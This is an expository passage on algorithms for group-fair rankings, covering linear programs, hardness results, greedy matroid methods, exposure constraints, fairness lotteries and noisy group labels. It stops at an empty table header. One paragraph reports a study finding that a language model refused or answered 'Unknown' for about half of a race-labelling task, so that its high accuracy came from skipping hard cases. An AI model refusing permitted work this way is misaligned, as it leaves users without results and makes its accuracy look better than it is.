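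Every corner is a fair ranking, so the linear program is exact for any values W. As with block marginals, every matrix that meets the group bounds on average can be produced by a lottery over fair rankings. A platform that shows one page and wants a lottery can therefore add individual bounds and still get the linear program's full utility. If it needs only the first two columns of N, it can toss a coin between the rankings (a1, b2) and (b1, a2), each of which has one member of each group. The conflict in N appears only when the lottery must also match the probabilities for the second page.

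### Ranking everyone

*Fairness in Aggregation* uses this linear program to merge several rankings, such as those of a hiring panel's members. The penalty for placing candidate i at position t is the total distance between t and the positions the members gave that candidate. In the shortlist version, every candidate left out is assigned position k + 1, and the linear program finds the best list exactly.

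The full version also ranks the candidates below position k, with bounds still only on the top k. A group's limit then covers only part of each member's row in the table, so the proof of total unimodularity no longer works. The paper proves that a more general problem is NP-hard. The task is to decide whether a ranking of all candidates can reach a target value when each candidate can have any value at each position and certain positions have bounds for disjoint groups.

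The proof encodes a logical formula whose variables each appear in at most three clauses. Each variable has three of the bounded positions and six candidates. The candidates form three groups, each with one candidate labelled "true" and one labelled "false", and the bounded positions must contain exactly one member of each group. All values are 0 or 1, chosen so that a variable's three positions yield the full 3 points only if the same label fills all of them. The candidates with the other label remain available for positions outside the bounds. Each clause has one such position, which yields a point only if it holds a candidate whose label makes the clause true. A ranking can achieve every point exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

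Unless P = NP, the theorem rules out any fast method for merging rankings fairly that works by solving the general problem. It does not prove that merging itself is hard, because merging is a special case in which the costs come from distances, and special cases can be easier. It also doesn't rule out fast methods for two or three groups, since the number of groups grows with the formula.

This hardness result is compatible with the 2018 flow algorithm, which ranks everyone exactly but requires the Monge condition. The NP-hard problem can violate that condition because a candidate can be valuable at one position and worthless at the next. Total distances from several input rankings can violate it too. Suppose one panel member ranks x first and y second, and another ranks y third and x fourth. The total distance for x is then 3 at every position, while the total distances for y at positions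 1 to 4 are 3, 1, 1 and 3. At positions 1 and 2, putting x above y gives a sum of 4, and the reverse gives 6. At positions 3 and 4, putting y above x gives the smaller sum, so no single order from best to worst fits both cases. With only one input ranking, the distances satisfy the condition.

For the full version, *Fairness in Aggregation* gives an algorithm that produces a ranking whose total distance is at most twice the minimum, compared with three times for earlier methods. The algorithm finds a fair top k with a linear program and then places the rest by ordinary matching. In tests on seven users' rankings of 268 films, with bounds for eight genres, a refined version of the algorithm came within 2% to 3% of the minimum total distance. On 25 experts' rankings of American football players, it came within 1%.

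### The closest fair ranking

Another way to measure a change to a ranking is the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs of items whose order the change reverses. The linear program can't minimise this distance because the marginal matrix doesn't record the relative order of pairs. *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* shows that a greedy algorithm can still find the fair ranking closest to a given one when there are bounds on several prefixes.

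For disjoint or nested groups, the sets of candidates that can be part of a valid top k form a matroid. A matroid is a family of sets that includes the empty set and every subset of each member, and in which a smaller member can always be extended to another member by adding some element of a larger one. Taking a good candidate early therefore never leads to a worse set overall, so a greedy choice is safe.

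When groups cross, the greedy choice may not reverse the fewest pairs. Suppose the top two may include at most one French speaker and one German speaker, and the original order is x, f, g, y, w, where x and y speak both languages, f speaks only French, g speaks only German and w speaks neither. The greedy choice takes x and must then skip to w. The resulting order x, w, f, g, y reverses three pairs, while f, g, x, y, w also meets the limits and reverses only two.

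Bounds on several prefixes give one matroid for each prefix, and these matroids must together form a flag matroid. A prefix's rank for a pool of candidates is the largest number of candidates from that pool that a valid prefix can contain. The sequence is a flag matroid if enlarging the pool never raises the rank of a shorter prefix by more than that of a longer one. For disjoint groups, it is enough that no minimum or maximum falls from one bounded prefix to the next, and that none rises faster than the prefix's length. Minimums of 3, 6 and 9 women in the top 10, 20 and 30 satisfy this. For nested groups, a stricter sufficient condition is that the bounds grow in proportion to the prefix's length, rounded down.

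The algorithm has two steps:

1. For each bounded prefix, go down the original ranking and select every candidate who can still join those already selected in a valid prefix of that length.
2. List the candidates selected for the shortest prefix, then those added for the next, and so on, keeping the original order within each part.

The flag condition ensures that everyone selected for a shorter prefix is also selected for the longer ones. For example, suppose the original order is a1, a2, b1, b2, c, with at most one member of group A allowed in the top two and at most two in the top four. The algorithm selects a1 and b1 for the top two, then a1, a2, b1 and b2 for the top four. The result is a1, b1, a2, b2, c, which reverses one pair.

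In 2022, Chakraborty, Das, Khan and Subramanian gave an algorithm with the same output for what they call block fairness, meaning bounds on several prefixes. Their proof takes any other fair ranking and swaps two candidates to bring it closer to the original. *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* points out that the swap can break a different prefix's bound. In the example, one fair ranking is a1, c, b1, b2, a2. Its top four include c where the algorithm's top four include a2, so the proof swaps the two. This restores the original order a1, a2, b1, b2, c, which breaks the bound on the top two because both are members of group A.

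The 2022 theorem is still true, and the new paper proves it differently. The proof compares rankings by the original positions of the candidates in each bounded prefix. The algorithm's top two candidates come from original positions 1 and 3, and the other ranking's come from 1 and 5. The top four come from positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the algorithm's ranking, and from 1, 3, 4 and 5 in the other. Each position in the algorithm's list is at least as high as the matching one in the other list, and the matroid structure guarantees that this holds against every fair ranking. A theorem about the Bruhat order, a standard way of comparing permutations, then implies that the algorithm's ranking reverses the fewest pairs of any fair ranking.

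Without the flag condition, the greedy approach can fail. The paper gives an example with 12 candidates in which the maximums for the top six and the top eight apply to different groupings. Two natural greedy methods each reverse 21 pairs, while the best ranking reverses 20. If the matroids for three prefixes are unrelated, even finding a valid ranking is NP-hard.

Merging several rankings is harder under this distance. With two input rankings and no bounds, either input is an optimal compromise. Adding maximums for disjoint groups in the top k makes the problem NP-hard. A fast algorithm can get within a factor slightly above 2 of the minimum when one prefix is bounded, and within a factor of 2.881 when several are.

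The table lists the main cases. "Monge values" are item-by-position values that satisfy the Monge condition, as discounted utilities do.

| Bounds | Groups | Objective | Exact or hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximums on prefixes | Disjoint | Monge values | Exact, by the greedy method or linear program |
| Minimums and maximums on prefixes | Disjoint | Monge values | Exact, by minimum-cost flow |
| Minimums and maximums on prefixes or separate blocks | Any, with few types | Monge values | Exact, by a table of combinations |
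| Maximums on prefixes | Crossing, three or more per item | Any | NP-hard even to find a valid ranking |
| Top k, with only k items ranked | Disjoint | Any values | Exact, by linear program |
| Top k, with everyone ranked | Disjoint, many groups | Any values | NP-hard |
| Top k, with everyone ranked | Disjoint | Total footrule distance to several rankings | Within a factor of 2; not proved hard |
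| Several prefixes that form a flag matroid | Disjoint or nested | Reversed pairs, one input ranking | Exact, by the greedy algorithm |
| Top k, with everyone ranked | Disjoint | Reversed pairs, two or more input rankings | NP-hard |
| Separate blocks plus individual bounds | Disjoint or nested | Average discounted utility of a lottery | Bounds met exactly, utility approximate |

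## What the bounds leave open for individuals and for order within a block

A page that lists five men and then five women satisfies a rule requiring equal numbers of each, but people look more at the top of the page. With the logarithmic discount, positions 1 to 5 have a total weight of 2.95 and positions 6 to 10 have 1.60, so the women get about 54% as much attention as the men.

This can easily happen because the four-step algorithm sorts each page by estimated utility. If every man on the page scores 0.71 and every woman 0.70, all five women end up in the bottom half. The gap is largest on the first page. On the second page, where the discount is flatter, the same arrangement gives the women 89% as much attention as the men. Prefix bounds shrink the gap but don't close it. If men and women alternate on the first page, starting with a man, the women still get only 80% as much attention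 as the men, mainly because a man holds the top position.

### Exposure constraints

Singh and Joachims define an item's exposure as the average discount of the positions where the lottery puts it. For item i, this is the sum of D(i, t) × v(t) over all positions t. A group's exposure is the average over its members, so groups A and B have equal exposure if

(1/|A|) × Σ D(i, t) × v(t) = (1/|B|) × Σ D(i, t) × v(t),

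where the left sum runs over the members of A, the right sum runs over the members of B, and |A| and |B| are the sizes of the groups. The discounts and group sizes are fixed numbers, so this is a linear condition on the marginals. A platform can add it to the linear program alongside the group bounds.

Singh and Joachims also give two versions that account for utility. One makes each group's exposure proportional to its average utility. The other makes each group's clicks proportional to its average utility, estimating clicks by multiplying an item's exposure by its relevance. Both are still linear because the utilities are known before the program runs. In their example with six job applicants, the men are about 4% more relevant than the women on average, but sorting by relevance gives the men 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of relevance.

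Proportional exposure is sometimes impossible. Suppose the three men have an average relevance of 0.81 and the three women 0.02. Under proportionality, the women should get about 2.5% of the men's exposure, but even in the bottom three of the six positions they get 55%. The linear program then has no solution unless the platform replaces the equality constraint with a minimum.

The same difficulty arises if we treat every person as a group of one. In the running example, the four positions have a total weight of 2.56, and a1 has 10 of the 24 units of utility. That entitles a1 to an exposure of 1.07, but the top position provides only 1.

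### Why rounding through blocks loses exposure

In the running example, groups A and B both have an average utility of 6, so equal and proportional exposure are the same. The sorted order a1, b1, b2, a2 gives group A an exposure of 0.715 and group B 0.565. With the exposure constraint, the linear program puts a1 first 59% of the time and b1 first otherwise, with b2 always third and a2 always fourth. This lowers the ranking's average utility from 17.91 to 17.61.

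The four-step algorithm then undoes the correction. It sums the marginals within each block, which retains only that a1 and b1 are always in the first block. It then sorts that block, which always puts a1 first, so the exposures return to 0.715 and 0.565. Block marginals preserve each group's average count, but exposure also depends on position within the page.

One repair is to shuffle each page at random instead of sorting it. Each item's expected exposure is then its page's average discount, so the block marginals determine each group's exposure. If the platform writes the exposure constraint with these average discounts, the final lottery satisfies it exactly. The worst-case utility guarantee doesn't change, because its proof only assumes that a page's discounted utility is at least what it would be if the utility were spread evenly over the page. But the typical loss is larger. For a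 first page whose items have utilities 10, 9, 8, down to 1, sorting gives a total of 29.97 and shuffling gives 24.99 on average, which is 17% less.

A platform with only two groups and no individual bounds can do better. It adds a bonus to the utilities of the group with less exposure, finds the best ranking that meets the group bounds, and adjusts the bonus until the group's exposure changes from too low to too high. At that point two rankings tie, and some mixture of them has exactly the right exposure. In the running example, a bonus of 2 for group B makes b1's utility equal to a1's. Both tied orders meet the group bounds, and mixing them 59 to 41 gives the linear program's solution. The Monge condition still holds with the bonus, so the exact methods from the previous section can find the rankings.

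This equalises exposure only on average. No single order of the four candidates gives both groups the same exposure, so the constraint does little for a shortlist that is drawn up only once.

### Near-equal members of the same group

Singh and Joachims acknowledge that their constraints do not address inequality within a group. Exposure still falls steeply from the first man to the second and third, though all three are almost equally relevant.

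Group bounds can make small differences in score decisive. Suppose the first page has exactly five places for women, and the fifth- and sixth-best women have scores of 0.701 and 0.700. Every recruiter who runs the search sees the fifth woman on the first page but has to go to the second page to find the sixth.

Singh and colleagues turn their principle about uncertain merit into a condition on lotteries. They call a lottery φ-fair, where φ lies between 0 and 1, if it satisfies this condition for every person and every k:

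chance of being in the top k ≥ φ × probability of truly belonging in the top k.

With φ = 1, a platform can meet the condition by drawing one plausible set of merits from its estimates and sorting by those merits. With a smaller φ, it can do this in a fraction φ of searches and sort by its best estimates in the rest, although a linear program may find a lottery over rankings with higher utility.

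If the first four women in the example are clearly ahead and, given the evidence, the fifth has a 55% chance of being better than the sixth, the rule puts the sixth on the first page in 45% of searches when φ = 1, and in at least 22.5% when φ = ½.

The lottery loses little expected utility. Let d be the difference between two people's estimated utilities, and suppose the errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation σ. When the two compete for one place, the lottery picks the lower-scored person with the probability that this person is really the better one, so the expected loss is d times that probability. The loss is small when d is small, and also when d is large, because the lottery then rarely picks the lower-scored person. It is greatest when d is about 1.06σ, where it is about 0.24σ before any discount for position.

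The rule has some limits:

- It protects people only from uncertainty. Singh and colleagues consider a ranking unfair only when it treats someone with more merit worse than someone with less, and the size of the difference doesn't matter. If the platform were certain that the fifth woman was better by 0.001, the sixth would have no claim to her place.
- It can conflict with the group bounds. If the scores imply that nine of the ten best candidates are men on average, guaranteeing all men their full chances takes nine positions. With a maximum of seven men per page, φ can be at most 7/9.
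- In the form of individual bounds (C, A), as Gorantla and colleagues use it, the rule covers only whole pages and not every prefix.

### Limiting how far anyone can fall

Some platforms can't use a lottery, perhaps because they have to justify one fixed list. In *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking*, Gorantla and colleagues instead limit the harm to individuals by bounding how far each person can fall. A ranking has underranking γ if nobody's new position is more than γ times their original one. With γ = 1.5, for example, the person who was 20th can't fall below 30th.

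Group bounds limit how small γ can be. Suppose that each page of ten may have at most seven men and the original list starts with a long run of men. The first page has room for only seven of them, so the eighth man falls to position 11 at best. The first ten pages have room for only 70, so the 71st man falls to position 101 at best. His position grows by a factor of 1.42, and further down the list the factor approaches 10/7, or about 1.43. No algorithm can guarantee a γ below 10/7 for lists of every length. If each page had to be half men and half women, this limit would be 2, and if each of four groups had to fill a quarter of every page, it would be 4.

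For bounds of three to seven, Gorantla and colleagues' algorithm achieves exactly 10/7:

1. Spread out the original list by putting seven people on each page and leaving three gaps. Numbers 1 to 7 go to positions 1 to 7, numbers 8 to 14 go to positions 11 to 17, and so on.
2. Go down the list and fill each gap with the next person whose group is still below its minimum on that page. Once every group has its minimum, take the next person who doesn't break a maximum.

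Step 1 moves nobody to a position more than 10/7 times their original one, and step 2 only moves people up. If each group has at least 70 members, the bounds hold on the first ten pages. At least seven of the original top ten also stay in the top ten.

High utility can't replace this guarantee, because of the two fair rankings that Gorantla and colleagues give as examples, the one with higher utility pushes people down further. But a limit of 10/7 still allows the person who was tenth to fall to 14th, which is on the second page. The method also produces one fixed list, so the sixth-best woman is below the fifth in every search.

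### Sharing the loss by lottery

If group bounds force some people down the ranking, a lottery can share the loss. *Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2021) illustrates this with eight people, numbered in their original order. Numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5 are men, and 3, 6, 7 and 8 are women. In every prefix of three or more people, each gender must make up at least half, rounded down.

The closest valid ranking is 1, 2, 3, 6, 4, 7, 5, 8. Number 4 loses one place and number 5 loses two, while the two best men lose nothing. Under these bounds, the highest positions the four men can hold are 1, 2, 5 and 7. These add up to 15, compared with 12 originally, so the men must lose at least three places between them. Sharing that equally would cost each man 0.75 places, and the following lottery does so:

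| Probability | Order |
|---|---|
| 4/16 | 1, 4, 3, 7, 2, 6, 5, 8 |
| 8/16 | 2, 1, 3, 6, 4, 8, 5, 7 |
| 1/16 | 2, 1, 3, 7, 5, 6, 4, 8 |
| 3/16 | 5, 1, 3, 7, 2, 6, 4, 8 |

(The paper prints the second order with its last two people the other way round. That would cost number 5 an average of 1.25 places, not the 0.75 that García-Soriano and Bonchi report.)

A lottery is maxmin-fair if nobody's expected outcome can improve without making things worse for someone who is no better off. The outcome can be the number of places gained or lost, or any other measure that subtracts a person's merit from the value of their position. García-Soriano and Bonchi prove that in a maxmin-fair lottery, the higher-scoring of two people in the same group gets a position worth at least as much on average as the other's. If there are two groups, or if the bounds only set maximums, such a lottery also minimises the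 gap between the best-off and worst-off people.

Their algorithm finds the lottery by repeatedly giving more weight to the people who are doing worst and searching for the valid ranking that helps them most. For prefix bounds, the algorithms of Celis and colleagues can do this search. The theorem applies to any set of valid rankings that can be searched this way quickly, so it also covers bounds on separate pages when there are only a few groups.

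García-Soriano and Bonchi tested this on the 1,000 highest-scoring men and the 1,000 highest-scoring women in the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Only four women were in the top 100. When roughly 30% of every prefix had to be women, the best fixed ranking moved the worst-off person down 358 places. With the lottery, the worst-off person dropped 186 places on average. Ranking quality, measured by discounted scores, fell by a further 0.9%, and the computation took less than an hour.

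On a list of 2,000 people, the 0.9% is weak evidence that the lottery is harmless. The lottery also moved most of the men down by about the same number of places. Measured in places, a fall from position 1 to 187 counts the same as a fall from 801 to 987, although the first loses the person far more attention. García-Soriano and Bonchi leave the choice of measure open. A measure based on the ratio of the two positions would protect the top of the list better.

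They also have an answer to the worry that outsiders can't check whether a one-off decision was random. The institution could publish the whole lottery, such as the four orders in the table, let applicants check their own average positions, and then draw one order in public.

### Drawing the group counts at random

The lotteries so far rely on comparisons between men's and women's scores. The method from *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* avoids them. It bounds each group's count in the top k positions, and three axioms determine its lottery:

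- People from the same group always appear in the order of their group's own ranking.
- Every permitted combination of group counts is equally likely, and no other combination occurs.
- Given the counts and the groups at the first i positions, the next two positions are as likely to go to groups A and B in that order as in the reverse order, for any two groups.

Only one lottery satisfies all three. For a page of ten with three to seven women, it draws the number of women from 3 to 7, each with probability 1/5, then draws their positions at random. The average is five women, and each position goes to a woman half the time, so men and women have equal exposure. In general, a group with bounds L and U gets each of the k positions with a probability between L/k and U/k, which no fixed ranking can achieve.

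The second axiom, oddly, makes the bounds determine the average makeup of a page as well as its limits. Suppose a platform requires at least three women on a page of ten as a safeguard and sets no maximum. If there are enough women, the lottery gives each number from 3 to 10 an equal chance, so the average page has 6.5 women. The argument for the axiom is that any permitted combination might be the best if scores can't be compared between groups. But the platform's choice of bounds then matters much more than it does in a method that maximises utility.

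With many groups there can be too many combinations to list, so the exact algorithm builds a table of how many ways the first group, the first two groups and so on can fill each number of positions. It then works backwards through the table, choosing each group's count with a probability proportional to the number of ways to complete the rest. Its running time grows as k² times the number of groups. A second algorithm picks a random point in a slightly enlarged region of fractional counts and rounds it, starting again if the result breaks a bound. Its samples are only approximately uniform. Its expected running time grows roughly as k² times the square of the number of groups if the bounds are far enough apart, but it was faster for long rankings in the paper's tests.

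One experiment used credit scores for 1,000 adults in Germany. People under 25 made up 15% of the pool but only 10% of the top 100. The bounds allowed each group's share of the top 100 to differ from its share of the pool by up to ten percentage points. Across 1,000 draws, the fraction of rankings with a person under 25 was about the same at every position, but with an earlier randomised method it fluctuated sharply between positions. The fixed ranking from Gorantla and colleagues' underranking algorithm had very high utility but put few people under 25 near the top.

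The utility in that comparison comes from the credit scores. If the scores understate how creditworthy young people are, a ranking that follows the scores closely will look better than it is.

### When scores understate one group's worth

A minimum normally lowers estimated utility because it overrides the scores, but it can raise true utility if the scores are biased. Kleinberg and Raghavan studied a simple model of this bias in 2018, in which evaluators divide the true worth of everyone in one group by the same number.

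Suppose there are four men worth 10, 8, 6 and 4, and four women worth exactly the same, but evaluators give the women half the scores they deserve: 5, 4, 3 and 2. The platform shows four people, sorts by score within any bounds, and gets these results:

| Rule | Order, with true worth | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| No bounds | man 10, man 8, man 6, woman 10 | 22.35 |
| Two women among the four | man 10, man 8, woman 10, woman 8 | 23.49 |
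| One woman in each pair of positions | man 10, woman 10, man 8, woman 8 | 23.75 |

Requiring two women recovers about 80% of the utility lost to bias. The rest is still lost because the page is sorted by the biased scores, which puts both men on top. Smaller blocks also correct this ordering, and the ranking in the last row is as good as sorting by true worth.

The platform doesn't need to know how strong the bias is. The rankings would be the same if evaluators had divided the women's scores by ten, because with these bounds the rankings depend only on the order within each group. If there were no bias, the bounds would not make the rankings worse, since the two groups are equally good.

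But the platform can't tell from the scores alone whether they are biased. If the women were worth 5, 4, 3 and 2, requiring two women would lower true utility from 20.20 to 19.27, a loss of 0.93. If the scores are biased, the rule gains 1.14. Assuming these are the only two possibilities, the rule raises expected utility if the platform thinks there is at least a 45% chance of bias.

The bias also has to be consistent. If evaluators underrate some women much more than others, the order among the women is wrong, and a minimum may bring in the wrong ones. A 2020 paper by Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi shows that representation constraints are enough for a fair ranking under strong assumptions about how scores are distributed. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* objects that unconscious bias is unlikely to be so systematic. The same objection applies to the uniform sampler, which relies entirely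 on the order within each group.

### When scores are less certain for one group

Scores can also disadvantage a group without being biased on average. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2024) gives an example with 12,000 applicants for 500 college places. Staff go down a ranked list, review each application properly and admit the qualified applicants until the places run out.

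The college has plenty of data on the 10,000 applicants in the majority group. Its model gives 1,000 of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1% chance. The college has little data on the 2,000 minority applicants, so the model gives each of them a 10% chance. These probabilities are calibrated, so one in ten of the people given a 10% chance, for example, is qualified. On average, then, 990 majority applicants and 200 minority applicants are qualified.

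If the college sorts by probability, the 1,000 strongest majority applicants come first and fill all the places before anyone reads a minority application. Proportional representation would put two minority applicants on every page of 12, since the minority makes up a sixth of the pool, but this barely helps because on average only one in ten of them is qualified.

Rastogi and Joachims propose a different rule, equal-opportunity ranking. At every point in the list, staff should have reached the same share of each group's qualified members, on average. The expected results for the college are:

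| Order of review | Applications reviewed to fill 500 places | Qualified majority applicants admitted | Qualified minority applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| By probability | 556 | 51% | 0% |
| Proportional representation | 652 | 49% | 5% |
| Equal opportunity | 1,302 | 42% | 42% |
| Random | about 5,040 | 42% | 42% |

Equal opportunity takes more than twice as much work as sorting. Random order is equally fair to both groups, but it takes almost four times as long as equal opportunity. Under equal opportunity, nearly eight of every 12 applications reviewed come from the minority, which proportional bounds would forbid because they allow only two. Bounds on group counts could still express equal opportunity, but they would have to be based on the model's probabilities rather than the groups' sizes.

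The merit-based lottery fails here as well. Suppose the college reviews each applicant with the probability that the model gives for that applicant being qualified. It then reviews 1,190 applications on average, which is also the expected number of qualified applicants. A qualified majority applicant has an 82% chance of a review, but a qualified minority applicant has only a 10% chance, because the evidence about minority applicants is poor.

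The algorithm for equal-opportunity ranking sorts each group by probability. At each position, it takes the next person from whichever group leaves the smaller gap between the shares of each group's qualified people found so far. In the college example, the gap never exceeds 0.07 percentage points. Rastogi and Joachims also prove that no ranking with the same gap can find many more qualified people.

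The rule was compared with several others in 100 simulations with two groups of similar size. Unfairness was measured as the gap between the two shares, summed over all prefixes. When the model was much less certain about one group, the new rule scored 1.07, proportional representation 11.09, the statistical test of Zehlike and colleagues 13.33, and sorting by probability 15.41. Even random rankings averaged 5.96, because a single random order is usually unbalanced somewhere. The new rule placed slightly more of the relevant people near the top than proportional representation did, but fewer than sorting did. When the model was nearly as certain about one group as the other, proportional representation scored 2.42 and sorting 2.63, so the choice of rule mattered much less.

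A platform that sees one group's members mostly below the top therefore has to work out why before it sets any bounds. If evaluators underrate the group's members, minimums based on the group's share of the pool can help. If the model has too little data on the group, those minimums may be far too low, and the matching maximums can do harm. The two problems can occur together, and equal-opportunity ranking then fails too, because it needs calibrated probabilities. Reviewing more people from the uncertain group supplies the data that the model lacks, so the difference in certainty should shrink over time. This depends on reviewers correctly judging everyone they review, and on the platform knowing which group each person belongs to.

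## Uncertain group labels

The bounds can only be checked if the platform knows each candidate's group, and often it doesn't. Jobindex, the Danish job portal, stopped asking new users for their gender in September 2021 so that recruiters couldn't take it into account. Kaya and Bogers had a stated gender for about 41% of the CVs there and inferred it from first names for another 36%, leaving 23% unknown. Other platforms ask, but many people prefer not to answer, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

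First names are a good guide to gender in Denmark, but race is much harder to infer. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested a range of tools on 17,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their race. The best tool labelled 78.5% of them correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, labelled only half of the voters and refused or answered "Unknown" for most of the rest. It was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, but the best conventional tool was right about 90.0% of those same voters, so Haiku's high accuracy came mostly from leaving the harder names unlabelled.

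Error rates also differ between groups. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) found that the standard US method, which uses surnames and places of residence, correctly identified 87% of White voters in a Florida sample but only 49% of Black voters. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, correctly identified 88% of White voters and 82% of Black voters.

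### What a 20% error rate does to a page of ten

Suppose a page has five people labelled as women and five labelled as men, and each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The expected number of women is

5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5.

The errors cancel on average, but the number of women still varies from page to page. Each of the ten people on a page adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the variance, so the standard deviation is √1.6, about 1.26 women. Only 32% of such pages have exactly five women, and 4.4% fall outside the recruiter's bounds of three to seven. Over ten pages, there is a 36% chance that at least one falls outside them.

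If 40% of the "woman" labels are wrong but only 10% of the "man" labels are, the expected number of women falls to 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.1 = 3.5, and 22% of pages have fewer than three. The standard deviation hardly changes. More searches won't fix this, because the average is too low. A page would need eight people labelled as women to average five women, but the maximum is seven.

One label can also be wrong more often than the other even when a tool mislabels men and women at the same rate. Take 1,000 electricians, 200 of them women, and a tool that mislabels 20% of each gender. It labels 160 women and 160 men as women, so half of those labels are wrong. Of the 680 people it labels as men, only 40 are women. A page with five people drawn at random from each labeled group has 2.8 women on average, and 41% of such pages have fewer than three.

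### Fair rankings built from guesses

Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested how much damage such errors do. They applied a LinkedIn algorithm that gives each group at least its share of every prefix, rounded down, to three real rankings: the chess players that Gorantla and colleagues later used, 3,308 US startup founders and 1,115 equestrian athletes. The source websites listed gender, and crowd workers judged each person's race from a photo. Three tools guessed race from names, a fourth guessed gender from first names, and a fifth guessed both from photos. The benchmark was the ranking that the algorithm produced from the listed genders and the crowd workers' race labels.

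For the chess players, every ranking based on guessed labels was much less fair than the target, and one was less fair than the original order. In that case, the tool had labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic men, and three Hispanic men as White. The algorithm then gave places meant for Hispanic men to other people, and actual Hispanic men were represented even less than in the original order. Similarly, places meant for women went to high-scoring men who were labelled as women.

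The equestrian rankings came closer to the target overall, but most tools confused Asian men with White men, so Asian men were ranked too low. Among the founders, all five people labelled as Hispanic men were White or Asian. Small groups are especially vulnerable to such errors because a few wrong labels can outnumber the group's real members.

In simulations with three or four groups, fairness declined as the error rate of the inferred labels rose, and at some error rates the original order was fairer than the fair ranking algorithm's output. The rankings' utility barely changed, so a platform that monitors only search quality would not notice the problem. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers should not use inferred labels in fair ranking algorithms unless the inferences are extremely accurate.

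### Replacing labels with probabilities

Mehrotra and Vishnoi keep the uncertainty instead of guessing. Their method sets maximums on every prefix, and works as follows:

1. Give each item i a probability P(i, l) of belonging to group l.
2. Replace the number of group l's members in the top k with its expected value, the sum of P(i, l) × R(i, t) over all items i and the first k positions t.
3. Loosen each maximum U(k, l) by a margin that shrinks as the maximum grows.
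4. Find the ranking with the highest utility that satisfies the loosened limits.

On the page where 40% of the "woman" labels are wrong, the probabilities sum to an expected 3.5 women and 6.5 men. The page would therefore violate a maximum of five men, even though five people are labeled as women and five as men.

The limit in step 3 is

Σ P(i, l) × R(i, t) ≤ U(k, l) × [1 + (c − √c/2) × γ(k)],

with

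γ(k) = 12 × log(2np/δ) × 1/√U(k),

where n is the number of positions, p is the number of groups, δ is the accepted probability of failure (at most ½), c is a chosen constant above 1, and U(k) is the smallest of the groups' maximums for the top k. (Mehrotra and Vishnoi's printed program omits a factor of c from the margin, but their proof uses it, and the utility guarantee can fail without it.)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the best ranking within these limits keeps every group's true count at or below U(k, l) × [1 + c × γ(k)] in every prefix. Its utility is at least as high as that of any ranking that meets the slightly tighter limits U(k, l) × [1 + (c − √c) × γ(k)] with the same probability.

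The margin prevents the program from rejecting good rankings that exceed a bound only slightly. Suppose the top two positions may include at most one woman, and the two best candidates each have a 51% chance of being a woman. The expected number of women is then 1.02, so without a margin the program would exclude that pair.

Finding the best ranking is harder when group labels are uncertain. An item that counts as 0.8 of a woman and 0.2 of a man can't pass through a single group's node in a flow network, and even checking whether any ranking satisfies the limits is NP-hard. Mehrotra and Vishnoi therefore solve the linear program and round its solution to a ranking. A single ranking drawn from a Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition of that solution can be badly unbalanced, so their procedure merges the rankings in the decomposition step by step, which keeps the expected counts close to the linear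 program's. This requires a wider margin and loses some utility.

### Why sampling labels doesn't work

Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that a simpler method can fail badly when the pool is large. The method draws a label for each person from the probabilities and then runs an ordinary fair ranking algorithm. Suppose thousands of excellent candidates each have a 1% chance of being a woman. Random draws will label dozens of them as women, and the algorithm will choose those people to fill the women's places because they have the highest scores. Nearly everyone on the page will then be a man, although the drawn labels make it look balanced.

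Giving each person their most likely label is no better. If each of the ten people on a page has a 51% chance of being a woman, the platform counts ten women when the expected number is 5.1.

### Why short lists stay uncertain

If each candidate is independently equally likely to be a man or a woman, the top two people have the same gender half the time, whatever the ranking. So no ranking method can put one man and one woman in the top two with more than 50% probability.

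Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove a more general limit. For equal representation of at least four groups, there are probabilities for which no ranking can stay within a margin of

√(log(1/(4δ)) / (2U))

above a maximum of U with probability 1 − δ, as long as this margin is at most 1. With δ = 5%, it is 40% for a maximum of five in the top 20, and 13% for a maximum of 50 in the top 200. For example, if each candidate has a 25% chance of belonging to a given group, the top 20 will include more than seven of its members 10% of the time.

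The paper's margin γ shrinks at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors, but those factors and the constant 12 are large enough to matter in practice. For one page of ten with two groups, a maximum of five and δ = 5%, γ is about 36. The guarantee would then allow more than 180 women on the page, so it rules out nothing. Unlike prefix bounds, bounds on separate pages don't benefit from longer lists, because errors can average out over only the ten people on each page.

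### When the probabilities are wrong

The guarantee assumes that the probabilities are correct and that one person's group membership is independent of another's. Both conditions can hold if a platform knows everyone's answers but randomly flips some to protect privacy. They are less plausible when a tool guesses gender from names. Suppose the five people labelled as women in the first example have names from a tradition that the tool often misclassifies, with a 20% chance that all five labels are wrong together. The page still has five women on average, but the chance of fewer than three rises from about 2% to 19%.

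The probabilities also have to be right for the people near the top, not just across the whole pool. Suppose half the people with a certain name are women, but evaluators underrate women, so only a third of the high scorers with that name are women. Ten of these high scorers on a page would count as five women, but on average only about 3.3 of them would be women.

Pipal and colleagues found a similar problem when they estimated party registration by race. The true gap between Black and White voters in the share registered as Democrats was 53 percentage points. Weighting each voter by name-based probabilities of race understated the gap by 58% to 81%, depending on the tool, while using the most likely label understated it by 36% to 65%. A method that used party registration as evidence about race, along with name and address, came within about one point of the true gap. The equivalent for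 a ranking would be to estimate group membership from names and scores together.

### Tests with noisy labels

Mehrotra and Vishnoi compared their method with three fair ranking algorithms that used each item's most likely label. In each trial, the methods ranked 25 of 500 items, with the aim to represent the groups equally. A score of 1 means the groups had equal numbers in every prefix checked, and 0 is the worst possible score.

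| Data | Most likely labels, 25 positions | Probabilities, 25 positions | Probabilities, 10 positions | Probabilities, 30 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
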